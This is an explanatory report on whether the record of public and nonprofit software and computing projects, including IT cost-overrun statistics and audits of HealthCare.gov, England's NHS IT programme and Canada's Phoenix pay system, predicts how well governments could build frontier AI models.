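# The record of public and nonprofit software and computing projects as evidence on public frontier AI

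## What public frontier AI means and what a track record can show

Public frontier AI means a general-purpose AI model, at or near the highest ability reached so far, that a government, university group, nonprofit or consortium of these has built and runs. Companies own all the current frontier models, and existing public and nonprofit models are weaker. A growing number of politicians and researchers want to change that. The objection they hear most often is that governments have a poor record with software, so they would be bad at frontier AI too. People can check that claim if they are careful about which record they use and what they think it predicts.

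Two opinion pieces from June 2026 are typical of the dispute. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) propose an AI Public Option, in which federal or state institutions under democratic control would develop and operate their own AI models. Companies could still sell theirs, but they would have to match or beat the public model to win business, much as private insurers would have to compete with a public health insurance plan. Their example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities trained on a public supercomputer. They admit that it doesn't seriously compete with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on benchmarks, but praise its transparency, sustainability and respect for copyright. The admission matters because a public model puts pressure on companies only in areas where buyers might switch to it, and on this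 evidence those areas are openness and legal compliance rather than ability.

A day earlier, Jeremy Nighohossian (2026) had argued the opposite in the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI*. Nighohossian, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, was responding to the columnist Ezra Klein and Senator Bernie Sanders, not to the other two. The article argues that government is decent at sending out Social Security checks but bad at producing commercial services quickly. It points out that the tax agency recently needed billions of dollars to update its systems, partly to replace a programming language that private industry has almost stopped using, and that HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, failed at launch after years of preparation. Nighohossian concludes that a government AI "would be obsolete before it was finished."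 The article also argues that rich companies have bid up the price of chips and engineers, that legislators would fight over where the data centers go, and that whoever held power could decide whether the model trusts the Wall Street Journal or the New York Times. Only the two IT examples are evidence about what governments have managed to do, though the arguments about cost and politics may be good reasons to oppose the idea.

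Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, are more ambitious than Sanders and Schneier. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosts their memo, and the 29 authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. They argue that no mid-sized country can reach the frontier alone but that a group could, because training a model costs the same however many countries use it, and members can split the cost. Members would also pool data and try to bring back researchers who have left. They consider the alternatives worse. A foreign company can cut off access to a closed model, and open models trail the frontier and may stop being released once security agencies start to worry about them. National champions, one per country, would duplicate spending.

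The memo acknowledges its weak points, mostly in the small print. Existing and planned computers would probably be enough to produce a frontier model in the next few years, but keeping up after that would probably require far more investment. The chips would still come from American companies. The main figure on talent, that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, counts anyone born outside those two countries, including people who have spent their careers in California.

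European governments have now announced something close to this plan. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland joined the European Commission in launching the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which combines public computing capacity with private money to create a research laboratory, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will be a nonprofit with €800 million in private commitments over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the start of work in the second quarter of 2027. For comparison, Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive training run of 2027 will cost $2.8 billion in hardware and electricity,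 excluding salaries. They warn that such projections are uncertain, and most of the outside forecasts they list are higher.

The remaining position is that governments should buy AI or partner with the firms that make it. Nighohossian argues that government "absolutely should use AI tools" but should no more develop its own than it should build a cellphone. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets out what buying involves without taking a side, though several of its authors have worked on public models. A ministry that pays a company per request gets the fastest start and needs almost no hardware, but it depends on the supplier for security and availability, its data leave government networks, and switching later gets harder. A government can also take a middle route by licensing a company's base model and adapting it on its own systems, or by partnering with firms, as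 France and Germany agreed to do in November 2025, when they arranged for Mistral and SAP to supply AI for public administration from European data centers.

### Public AI, sovereign AI and shares in AI companies

People in this debate often use "public AI" and "sovereign AI" interchangeably. Sovereign AI is the idea that each country needs AI infrastructure at home. A data center outside Paris owned by an American company might meet that need, but the French public would have no say over it. Sanders and Schneier call sovereign AI a frequent marketing scheme for companies that want to sell to governments. A more useful check, from Cominassi and Bani's *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, is to ask who pays for a system, who controls it and who decides what it is for. Knowing that a system is publicly funded answers only the first question. The multinational blueprint mixes public and sovereign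 AI, since it seeks sovereignty through collective public governance.

The record of public software projects is very little evidence on whether governments should own shares in AI companies, because a shareholder doesn't train models. Senator Sanders wants the public to own 50% of companies such as OpenAI through a wealth fund. Cappelletti and Kim (2026), in *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*, report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the senator he liked the general idea but couldn't support 50%. Altman has since suggested 5%, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Michael Bloomberg (2026), in *Government-owned AI is a terrible idea*, objects that both parties are drawn by the money and neither is thinking long-term. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier worry that a government which profits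 from AI stocks will go easy on AI companies, and they point to Norway, where they think the state's stake in oil has held back climate policy.

Sitaraman and Pascal use "public AI" more broadly in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, to include utility-style regulation of private AI firms. In response, Lockwood (2024) asked in *A critique of the call for public AI* what would stop the industry from moving to countries without such rules. Evidence from public software and computing projects can't settle that question either, because it is about regulation.

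### How developers make a large language model

Developers first collect text, mostly from the public internet, remove junk and duplicates, and split the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the first and usually longest training stage, a cluster of chips runs the model through these tokens, and the model predicts each next one. After each batch, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions slightly. Post-training then makes the model usable by training it to follow instructions, reason through problems, use tools and refuse harmful requests. This stage relies on examples and ratings from experts, and Abecassis and colleagues note that such data are the most expensive to get and that companies usually keep theirs private. Developers evaluate the model's abilities and dangers throughout.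 Finally, they serve the model, which means running it on demand for users, day and night.

A simple formula gives the size of the pre-training job. Take a model with N parameters. To process one token, the chips multiply each parameter by some input and add the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter, or 2N. This forward pass produces a prediction. The backward pass then works out how to reduce the error, and it needs two calculations of about the same size: one finds how to change the parameters, and the other carries the error back to the earlier layers of the network. That adds 4N. Each token therefore costs about 6N operations, and for D tokens:

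Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴, operations. If a modern AI chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, Jupiter, the public supercomputer in Germany, would need about a week using all 24,000 of its chips. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times more text, would need a hundred times more compute. That would take the same machine about two years, and the frontier would have advanced by the time it finished.

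In the formula, N should count only the parameters a model uses for each token, which in many recent models is a fraction of the total. The formula covers only the final pre-training run, so it leaves out post-training, experiments and failed runs. It also omits the extra compute that long documents require. Serving a model needs only the forward pass, which takes 2N operations per token. Popular services process more than three times as many tokens as the model trained on, and by that point serving has used as much compute as pre-training.

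### Which bodies count

The relevant record comes from projects in which a public or nonprofit body controls the goals and money, even if firms supply some of the parts. Lu and colleagues use a broader definition that includes private companies a government can steer. That suits their purpose, but a steered company still hires, pays and buys like a company, so its success is weak evidence of whether a public body could do the same.

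The remaining bodies differ widely. Government agencies work under civil service rules and procurement law, and people who say "the public sector can't do this" usually have these agencies in mind. Contractor-run national laboratories avoid some of those rules. The US Department of Energy owns Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for instance, but a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the nonprofit Battelle employs the staff. University consortia, such as the one behind Apertus, share researchers and time on a public supercomputer. Spain's ALIA models come from a similar setting, with the Barcelona Supercomputing Center coordinating the work. Nonprofits such as the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle can set their own pay, within what donors and grants allow. Software foundations such as the Linux Foundation and the Apache Software Foundation manage the money, trademarks and rules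 for projects, but mostly don't write the software. The programmers often work at companies.

Almost none of these bodies works without firms, so defining "public" as free of companies would leave almost no record to examine. Sitaraman and Pascal describe AI as a stack of layers, with hardware at the bottom, then cloud infrastructure, then data and models, then applications. They point out that the makers of the key hardware face little or no competition. A public laboratory buys its chips from the same few suppliers as everyone else. They even deny that the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that gives researchers access to computing, is truly public. The physics laboratory CERN, a popular model for an international AI project, has partnered with Mistral on AI for science.

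### Four separate tests

"Can a public body build frontier AI?" hides at least four questions, and a body can pass one and fail the next.

1. Can it complete a large training run? The target stands still here. The team needs the chips, the data and enough skill to keep a long job alive, and at the end it either has a working model or it doesn't.
2. Can it keep pace? Abecassis and colleagues have the cost of the leading run growing 2.4 times a year. A laboratory that matched the frontier once and then kept its budget flat would, two years later, be spending about a sixth of what the leader spends.
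3. Can it run a reliable service? Users expect answers within seconds, at all hours, along with support and security fixes. A public body could pass this test with somebody else's open model. The multinational blueprint mostly leaves the matter to its members.
4. Can it do these things safely? This covers finding, reducing, monitoring and responding to the ways the system can cause harm, including theft of the model itself. Passing the other three doesn't imply passing this one, and a stronger model makes it harder.

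Apertus passes the first test and, by its own admirers' account, not the second. HealthCare.gov is an example of the third.

### What past projects can predict

The standard way to forecast from a track record is to use a reference class, which is a set of finished projects that resemble the new one. The forecaster starts from the spread of their results, then adjusts for whatever is special about the new case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this because people who plan from inside a project tend to be too optimistic. If 30 of 100 comparable projects went badly over budget, the forecaster starts with a 30% chance that the next one will too.

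The main difficulty is deciding which past projects are comparable to public frontier AI. A government benefits website has to connect old databases and work for the whole public by a date fixed in law. A training run is one very large calculation on one machine, and engineers can restart it from a saved copy when something breaks. Supercomputing projects therefore look like a much better comparison for training a model, and websites a better one for offering it to the public as a service. A single case can also belong to two classes. Nighohossian cites HealthCare.gov as evidence that government can't build software. Sitaraman and Pascal cite the same failure as evidence of what happens when government contracts the work out, and conclude that it should hire more technologists of its own. Deciding between these readings would require comparing projects that agencies built themselves with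 projects they contracted out.

Press coverage also distorts the count. If 100 of 1,000 government software projects fail, and the press covers 80% of the failures and 5% of the successes, readers hear about 80 failures and 45 successes. They would conclude that 64% of government software projects fail, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the error is plausible because the press rarely covers a tax system that works. Public AI also has the opposite problem. Most accounts of training runs come from people who finished one, since a university group that gave up halfway has little reason to publish.

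The record of public projects also lacks a comparison with private ones. Auditors and legislators expose government failures, while a firm can usually abandon a software project quietly. Most companies also fail to reach the frontier of AI. Abecassis and colleagues observe that Meta appears to have struggled to get there despite abundant computing power and data. Comparing the average public project with the world's two or three most successful AI companies therefore confuses the effect of public ownership with the effect of not being one of the winners. How much this matters depends on the question. A finance minister who wants to know whether a billion euros will produce a frontier model needs the failure rate of public projects, and may not care much whether private challengers fail too. But anyone who claims that public control causes these failures needs to compare the public rate with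 the private one.

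## Statistics on cost overruns in large software projects

Most of the careful figures on how public and private IT projects turn out come from one research group at Oxford, led by Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies big projects of every kind, and Alexander Budzier, a former McKinsey consultant. They have found that a typical IT project costs roughly what its sponsors budgeted, while a minority cost several times as much. People who say that government IT always fails usually imagine instead that nearly every project runs somewhat over budget.

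### The Oxford datasets

Flyvbjerg and Budzier compare a project's final cost with the estimate made when the project was approved. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) does this for 1,471 projects. According to *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013), 1,180 of these came from forms that US federal agencies file with the White House budget office, 149 from American and British government audit reports, and 142 from organizations that opened their records. The researchers had approached about 200 private organizations, and 20 took part. *Overspend?* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012) uses similar sources for a sample of public projects only.

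*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects completed between 2002 and 2014. Data on 2,653 of them came from freedom of information requests to the US government. For the rest, the researchers contacted 367 firms. The 29 that provided data included consultancies with records of many clients' projects. The dataset has both a budget and a final cost for 4,677 projects, most of them small, with a median budget of $700,000. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares 5,360 IT projects with 22 other kinds of project, from solar farms to the Olympic Games.

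| Sample | IT projects | Mean cost overrun | Size of the tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011 | 1,471 (92% public) | 27% | 1 in 6 averaged 200% over budget |
| Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2012 | 1,355 (all public) | Not given; typical project 0% | 18% went more than 25% over |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2022 | 4,677 (about 60% public) | 80%; median 0% | 11% went more than 100% over |
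| Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2026 | 5,360 (mix not given) | 73% | 18% went more than 50% over |

The 11% figure and the 26.5% reported in the 2022 paper describe the same 495 projects in the tail. The *Author's clarification* (2023) explains that 26.5% is their share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget. They make up 11% of all 4,677 projects.

These samples come from the same group and probably overlap, so the four tables are not four independent confirmations. Some outside support comes from Eveleens and Verhoef's study of 867 projects at a single organization, which Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe in their review of earlier research. The average overrun was 286%, but the median project came in 38% under budget.

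### Power laws and misleading averages

Human height has a thin tail. Nobody is ten times taller than average, so adding one person barely changes the average height of a large crowd. But one billionaire can have more money than everyone else in a room combined. Wealth roughly follows a power law, which means that each doubling in size makes a case rarer by the same factor.

IT overruns look more like wealth. Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted a power law to the projects that cost more than twice their budget. If x is the final cost divided by the budget, the share of those projects that exceed any given x is about:

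P(ratio > x) = (x / 2)^−1.3, for x above 2

The published exponent is 2.3 because it describes the density curve, whose exponent is one higher than the 1.3 used here. Doubling x, the ratio of cost to budget, multiplies the share of projects above it by 2^−1.3, or 0.41. So of the projects that cost more than twice their budget, about 41% cost more than four times their budget, 16% more than eight times and 7% more than sixteen times. Under a bell curve, a project costing more than sixteen times its budget would be practically impossible. Beyond ten times the budget, the real tail is even fatter than the formula predicts.

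The worst overrun in the 2022 sample was a small workflow customization budgeted at $1,500 that ended up costing $425,000. It alone accounts for about 6 of the 80 percentage points in the mean overrun of 4,677 projects. Larger samples tend to include more extreme cases and so have higher means. This may be part of the reason the group's figure rose from 27% to 80% in eleven years, though the mix of projects also changed.

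The published figures are enough to work out how the remaining projects did. The 2026 table gives a mean overrun of 73% and puts 18% of projects more than 50% over budget. For those 18%, strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* quotes an average overrun of 447% from a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner. If r is the average overrun of everyone else, then:

0.18 × 447 + 0.82 × r = 73

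r = (73 − 80.5) / 0.82 ≈ −9

The other 82% therefore finished about 9% under budget on average. A newsletter summary of the group's 2025 paper by Percival gives 453% instead of 447%, which, with the unrounded share of 18.26%, puts the others 12% under budget. Either way, fewer than one project in five accounts for the whole average overrun. A finance ministry that added a 73% reserve to every IT budget would give most projects money they didn't need and still not cover the worst overruns.

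However, Budzier and Flyvbjerg argue that when a project finishes more than 30% under budget, it is usually because someone cut its funding. The averages also count a $1,500 project as heavily as a $500 million one, so they don't measure the share of public money spent on overruns.

In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025), the group makes a stronger claim, that IT is the only one of 23 project types whose cost risk has an infinite mean. The mean is infinite when the exponent in the formula above is 1 or less, and Percival reports 0.92. The average would then keep climbing as more projects enter the sample. But the 2022 estimate was 1.3, which gives a finite mean, and the same paper found that the exponent generally falls as the analyst starts the tail further out. The claim thus depends partly on the choice of cut-off. It also can't be literally true, because no sponsor has infinite money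 and somebody eventually cancels the project, but the case for planning around the tail holds even if the mean is finite.

### The Standish Group's success rates

Politicians and journalists often quote bleaker figures from the Standish Group, a private research and advisory firm. Brookings (2015), for example, reported that only 6.4% of federal IT projects with at least $10 million in labor costs succeeded between 2003 and 2012. This seems to be a misquotation. Standish ran the numbers for the magazine Computerworld after HealthCare.gov's launch, and the resulting article, CIO's *website 'didn't have a chance in hell'*, discusses "commercial and government" IT together and doesn't limit the 3,555 large projects to the federal government. Standish classed 52% of them as challenged, meaning late, over budget or disappointing to users, and 41.4% as failures that their owners abandoned or restarted.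 Because these figures apparently combine companies and agencies, they can't show that agencies do worse.

The definition of success is also very strict. According to *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023), the original 1994 report counted a project as successful only if it was on time, on budget and had every feature in the original specification. Only 16.2% qualified. Eveleens and Verhoef objected that this definition measures how close a project came to its first estimates, so it reflects the quality of the forecasting as much as the work. An agency would pass if it padded its budget but fail if it sensibly dropped a feature nobody wanted. Strict combined tests make almost any kind of project look bad. Budzier's current database has more than 22,000 projects from every sector, and only 8% of them finished both on budget and on time,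 according to the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026). By comparison, 6.4% for large software projects is not remarkable.

Other critics doubt the data. *A Brief History of the Waterfall Model* (2025) reports Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold's complaint that Standish asked IT executives for stories of failure, which would bias the sample toward failures. Outsiders can't check this because, according to *Predicting Agile Success* (2026), Standish neither shows researchers its full investigation nor explains how it picks participants. The best-known figure from 1994, 189%, has also been read in two ways. *Mitigating Risks* treats it as the final cost as a percentage of the estimate, or an 89% overrun, while Budzier and Flyvbjerg list it as an overrun. For comparison, they cite a review of ten surveys from 1984 to 2002 that found average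 cost overruns of 33–34%. The Standish rates are too unreliable to use as a base rate for anything, including public AI.

### Whether public projects do worse than private ones

The most detailed comparison is McKinsey's *Unlocking the potential of public-sector IT projects*, which analyzes more than 6,000 projects completed between 2001 and 2017. McKinsey produced it with Oxford Global Projects, which Budzier runs. Both firms sell advice, so they have some interest in governments worrying about cost overruns.

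| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Over budget | Nearly 1 in 2 | About 1 in 3 |
| At least 100% over budget | 14% | 7% |
| 400% over budget | 4% | 1% |
| Late | 8 in 10 | Just over 1 in 2 |
| Average time to complete | 3.9 years | 2.4 years |

McKinsey adds that the average cost overrun was nearly three times higher in the public sector. The 2022 paper has the same gap, with mean overruns of 110% for public projects and 40% for private ones. The medians are much closer. The median public project finished on budget, and the median private project finished 10% under. So public projects do worse on cost mainly because they go far over budget more often.

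Neither analysis adjusts this gap for project size, and the public projects were bigger, with a median budget of $1.7 million in the 2022 sample against $400,000 for private ones. Indirect evidence suggests that size doesn't explain the gap. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues split all their projects into three groups by budget, the tails looked alike, and splitting them by duration made no significant difference either. They also found no significant difference between the tails of the government and company data. But these tests compare the shape of the tails and don't test whether a public project is more likely than a private one of equal size to end up in the tail.

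Earlier work by the same group gives mixed results. In 2011, Flyvbjerg and Budzier reported "little difference" between public and private projects, but only 8% of their sample was private. That is about 118 projects, of which perhaps 20 would be extreme cases, and a sample that small could easily miss a real difference. McKinsey's *Mitigating risk in IT megaprojects* reports that public projects are six times as likely to overrun as comparable private ones and attributes this to the public projects' length. In McKinsey's larger comparison, the ratio is only about one and a half.

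Project length probably explains some of the gap between public and private overruns, though it is hard to say how much. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each additional year adds 4.2 percentage points to the average overrun of a public project. Public projects take 1.5 years longer than private ones, which at that rate would add about 6 points, but the gap in the 2022 data is 70 points. McKinsey describes a much steeper, exponential rise in overruns with planned duration in the public sector and no significant relationship in the private sector.

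The sampling also makes companies look better than they are. Federal agencies had to disclose their records, while firms volunteered theirs, and more than nine in ten of the firms that the researchers contacted for the 2022 paper did not contribute. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that firms willing to share their data are probably better at managing projects. The researchers also excluded terminated projects. McKinsey notes that most companies, unlike many public bodies, have procedures for cancelling failing projects. A company's failing project may therefore be cancelled and left out of the data, while an agency's continues to the end and counts as a large overrun.

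Public projects have higher average cost overruns than private ones and about twice as many extreme overruns, but these studies don't establish that public projects do worse than private projects of the same size. Public projects are also late more often, and the typical one in the 2012 sample took 24% longer than planned, but none of these studies compares delays in public and private projects of the same size.

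### Applying the figures to AI training

A base rate is useful for AI only if a training project shares the features that make IT projects go over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the most important feature is dependence between components. They simulated a project with 300 components. About half affected no others, most of the rest affected between one and five, one affected 25, and one affected 75. In each of 5,000 runs, one random component overran, and the researchers assumed that the overrun spread in full to every component that depended on it, then to whatever depended on those. The projects' total costs followed a power law even though the initial overruns did not. This shows that dependence could produce the pattern, but the researchers say they haven't tested the mechanism on real projects.

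A pre-training run has much less of this kind of dependence than a benefits system. Its chips depend on one another, but engineers can restart from a saved copy, so a chip failure wastes hours or days of computing and requires no redesign. The IT figures are a fairer starting point for estimating overruns on a public chatbot that checks people's identities and looks up their benefits, because it would have all the usual dependencies of an IT system.

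Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that projects are three times as likely to become extreme overruns when the people involved describe them as unique. A laboratory that repeats a published training recipe on a bigger machine runs less risk of an overrun than one that tries a new design on new chips. A public laboratory at the frontier would sometimes have to try the new design, because there would be no published recipe to follow.

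A computing cluster consists of thousands of identical units, much like a solar farm, and might have similarly small cost overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that overruns averaged 12% for the four project types they call modular natives, including solar and wind power, and 54% for all other types. But they had already ranked the project types by overrun and chose those four from the types with the lowest, so part of the gap comes from the selection. It is still plausible that repetition reduces risk, though this would apply more to the hardware than to the data preparation and research around it.

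Evidence on whether larger projects do worse is mixed. Standish's numbers suggest that large projects almost never succeed, but in the 2022 sample the tails of the overrun distribution were similar for small and large budgets. McKinsey's *Delivering large-scale IT projects on time, on budget, and on value* puts the average overrun for projects above $15 million at 45%, between the 27% and 80% that the Oxford group found in samples that include many smaller projects. Frontier AI would be at or beyond the upper end of the budgets in these data. The largest initial budget in the 2022 sample was about $594 million, roughly a fifth of what Abecassis and colleagues project for the most expensive training run of 2027.

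A training run lasts weeks or months, which is short for an IT project, but the program around it lasts years. Delay would do more harm to a public AI laboratory than to a payroll system, because frontier models keep improving. Public projects in the 2012 sample lasted 35 months on average. A project planned for 35 months that slips by the typical 24% finishes about eight months late. In that time, the cost of the leading training run would rise by about 85% at the growth rate that Abecassis and colleagues give.

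Cost overrun may also be the wrong measure. A government can buy a fixed amount of computing time and stop training when it runs out. If the work goes badly, the project stays on budget but the public gets a weaker model. That project would count as a success in these datasets. McKinsey found that virtually none of the public projects in its database had measured their benefits after completion, so data on benefits couldn't be used to correct the error.

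Critics who cite these overruns against a public AI laboratory have no equivalent figure for how often OpenAI or Google goes over budget on a training program. The 2022 sample ends in 2014 and McKinsey's in 2017, before companies were spending billions of dollars on language models, and the 23 project types in the newest dataset don't include data centers or AI training. The most common systems in the 2022 sample manage supply chains, company resources and staff, so critics are comparing a public AI laboratory with that kind of software.

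## Official reports on failed government IT projects

Overrun statistics show how often public IT projects go wrong but reveal little about why. Auditors and inspectors general have better evidence on causes because they can read internal emails and interview the officials and contractors involved. Four of their best-known cases are HealthCare.gov in the United States, the National Programme for IT in England's health service, Canada's Phoenix payroll system and the FBI's Virtual Case File. These cases can help us judge whether an AI laboratory would run into the same problems, but not how common failure is, since they are famous because they failed.

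Auditors also know how the project ended, which makes every ignored warning look decisive, although successful projects may have ignored warnings too. One official involved in HealthCare.gov recalled a sense before the launch that "it is always like this on major projects."

### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created online marketplaces where Americans could compare private health plans, apply for subsidies and buy insurance. States could build their own, and the federal government had to run one for the states that didn't. In January 2011 the health department gave this job to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the big public insurance programs. The federal site needed an account system to verify identities, a core system to determine eligibility and enroll people, and a data hub to check applications against the records of other agencies,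 such as the tax service.

Nobody was in charge of the whole project. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the health department's watchdog, interviewed 86 people for its case study. When asked who had led the work, staff named four different divisions, and several named vacant positions. The White House's chief information officer had warned in late 2011 that leadership was fragmented and recommended appointing a chief executive, but CMS never gave anyone overall responsibility.

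Officials also spent much of the available time on policy. In 2010 the department's leaders thought that as few as eight states would use the federal site, but 37 did in its second year. Contractors had to start building before CMS had decided what it wanted, and CMS kept changing the requirements into 2013. One late decision was whether every member of a family had to verify their identity or only one.

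CMS spread the work across 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Federal Marketplace*. It didn't plan for a lead systems integrator, a company or team responsible for making all the parts work together. An agency official told the inspectors that CMS considered CGI Federal, the company building the core, to be the integrator. The Washington Times (2015) reported that CGI Federal didn't consider itself the integrator.

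To save time, CMS awarded 55 of the 60 contracts under existing agreements. Only 16 companies could bid to build the core. Four did, and CMS found only CGI Federal's proposal technically acceptable. The contract reimbursed the company's costs and added a fixed fee, so the government also paid for the hours spent correcting defects. CMS then told CGI Federal to use a database product that few people at either organization had worked with, although the company had warned that this could delay the project. Another contractor, QSSI, used the same product for the data hub without reporting the same problems. QSSI had hired enough specialists, but according to CMS and the database vendor, CGI Federal never did.

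*Healthcare.gov* (2014), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, reports that CMS moved a review of the core system's readiness from March to September 2013, just weeks before the launch. The parts arrived too late for anyone to test the system end to end. On 26 September, technical officials found that the site could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned, and they asked the hosting company to double its computing capacity in 72 hours. The company rented planes to bring in equipment. CMS leaders never formally discussed a delay. Some staff thought the law required a launch on 1 October, but it actually required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January.

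On 1 October 2013, HealthCare.gov had 250,000 simultaneous users, five times as many as expected, and outages began within two hours of launch. Only six people managed to submit an application and choose a plan that day. The first bottleneck was the account system. QSSI, which had also built that system, said it hadn't known every visitor would have to go through it. The core of the site had worse defects, but engineers couldn't see how bad those were until they fixed the account system.

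The estimated value of HealthCare.gov's six main contracts rose from $464 million to $824 million by early 2014, and the contract for the core system rose from $58 million to $207 million. The Washington Times (2014) reported that a GAO director testified that CMS had committed $840 million to the site and its supporting systems by March 2014. The increase on the six contracts is 78%, about the same as the mean overrun in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' 2022 sample, so the project was not an extreme case by cost alone. Some of the increase paid for work that CMS added later.

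### The repair of HealthCare.gov

Three weeks after the launch, the health department announced new leadership for the repair. The US chief technology officer recruited several leaders and engineers from top technology firms who had not helped build the site. These outsiders mattered a great deal, but CMS staff and the original contractors worked alongside them, some sleeping in nearby hotels and working 24-hour shifts. People often credit the repair to a handful of Silicon Valley engineers alone.

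The new team assigned tasks by skill and availability, regardless of employer. Most of its other changes were basic. One member recalled that at first the engineers often learned from CNN whether the site was up, so CMS bought monitoring tools. CMS also brought the separate command centers into one place and hired QSSI as the systems integrator it had lacked. The board that approved software changes, which had often cancelled its meetings before the launch, now met daily. The team also decided to fix the existing code because starting again would have taken too long.

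The site was working 42% of the time in early November and more than 90% by the end of the month. It could then handle over 35,000 simultaneous users, about a seventh of the number on the first day, and visitors had to wait in a virtual queue at busy times. Still, 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrollment period, and the HHS Office of Inspector General reported that the second one "ran smoothly." Other parts of the system took longer to fix. In February 2014 it still couldn't resolve 2.6 million of 2.9 million mismatches between applications and government records, and staff were handling payments to insurers manually.

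The repair of HealthCare.gov is good evidence that government can run complex software. The same agency, with mostly the same contractors and code, got a very large service working in two months once it had clear leadership and experienced engineers. But the site was central to the president's signature law, and the engineers who came to help put their lives on hold to fix it. CMS borrowed staff from its other programs, and some key people later left to avoid the strain. A laboratory trying to stay at the frontier for years couldn't work this way. Costs also kept rising after the repair. CMS replaced CGI Federal with Accenture in January 2014 on a $91 million contract, and by June the cost had passed $175 million.

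### The National Programme for IT

England's health department launched the National Programme for IT in 2002. Its main goal was to give every patient an electronic record that hospitals, family doctors and community clinics could all use. The department signed five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion in total, with four suppliers. By the end of 2007, the suppliers were supposed to deliver record systems to most family doctors and to every NHS trust, the local bodies that run hospitals and other services.

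By March 2011, only 19 of the 171 acute hospital trusts in the original contracts had one of the programme's care records systems, according to the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). One supplier had left and the Department of Health had fired another. The auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records so far was not value for money. Scaling back the plan saved very little. In London, the department dropped all 1,243 family doctors' practices and about half of the hospital trusts, but cut only £73 million from a contract of about £1 billion because it had to pay more to adapt the software to each remaining trust.

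The Public Accounts Committee's *Dismantled National Programme for IT in NHS* (2013) blames poor negotiating, weak management and a failure to understand how complex the work was. The Department of Health also underestimated how hard it would be to persuade trusts to accept systems that somebody else had bought for them. It had promised to make 160 trusts available to one supplier, CSC, and couldn't. So when CSC fell badly behind, the department was also in breach and had little leverage over the company.

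The government announced in 2011 that it would break the programme up. Two years later the department forecast a total cost of £9.8 billion, less than the £11.4 billion expected in 2011. The forecast left out the future costs of CSC's record system and of a legal dispute with Fujitsu, the supplier the department fired. The programme might therefore appear as a mild success in a dataset of cost overruns, even though it never delivered what it was meant to.

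The benefits are hard to judge. The department estimated them at £3.7 billion by March 2012, about half of what it had spent, and forecast £10.7 billion over the life of the systems. The National Audit Office's *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013) points out that about two-thirds of the £10.7 billion was still in the future. Nobody could compare the total with the original expectations, because the department hadn't fully recorded them at the start.

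### Phoenix and its replacement

In 2009 Canada began to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 federal employees. The government budgeted C$310 million, half of it for new software called Phoenix, and expected to save C$70 million a year, mainly by employing fewer pay specialists.

In 2012 the contractor, IBM, estimated that building and introducing Canada's Phoenix pay software would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives in charge never asked for more money, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). Instead they removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including retroactive pay, and skipped some of the testing. In June 2015 they cancelled the only pilot because the software had major defects and rescheduling it would have delayed the launch. Less than two weeks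 before the launch, the consulting firm Gartner warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system in parallel. The executives went ahead with 34 departments in February 2016 and the other 67 in April. A year later, about half of employees had an error in their paycheck.

The deputy minister, the department's top civil servant, could have stopped the launch of Phoenix but got all information about the project from the executives running it. Those executives had also commissioned a supposedly independent review and approved its list of interviewees, all of whom were project staff. The auditors called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight." The *Message from the Auditor General of Canada* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2018) adds that the audit can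 explain how the project failed but not why nobody stopped it.

Anyone who judges projects by their cost overruns could easily miss Phoenix too, since the executives cut the software to fit the budget. A senior official said in 2025 that fixing the pay problems afterwards had cost taxpayers more than C$5 billion, according to the Global Payroll Association's *Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation*.

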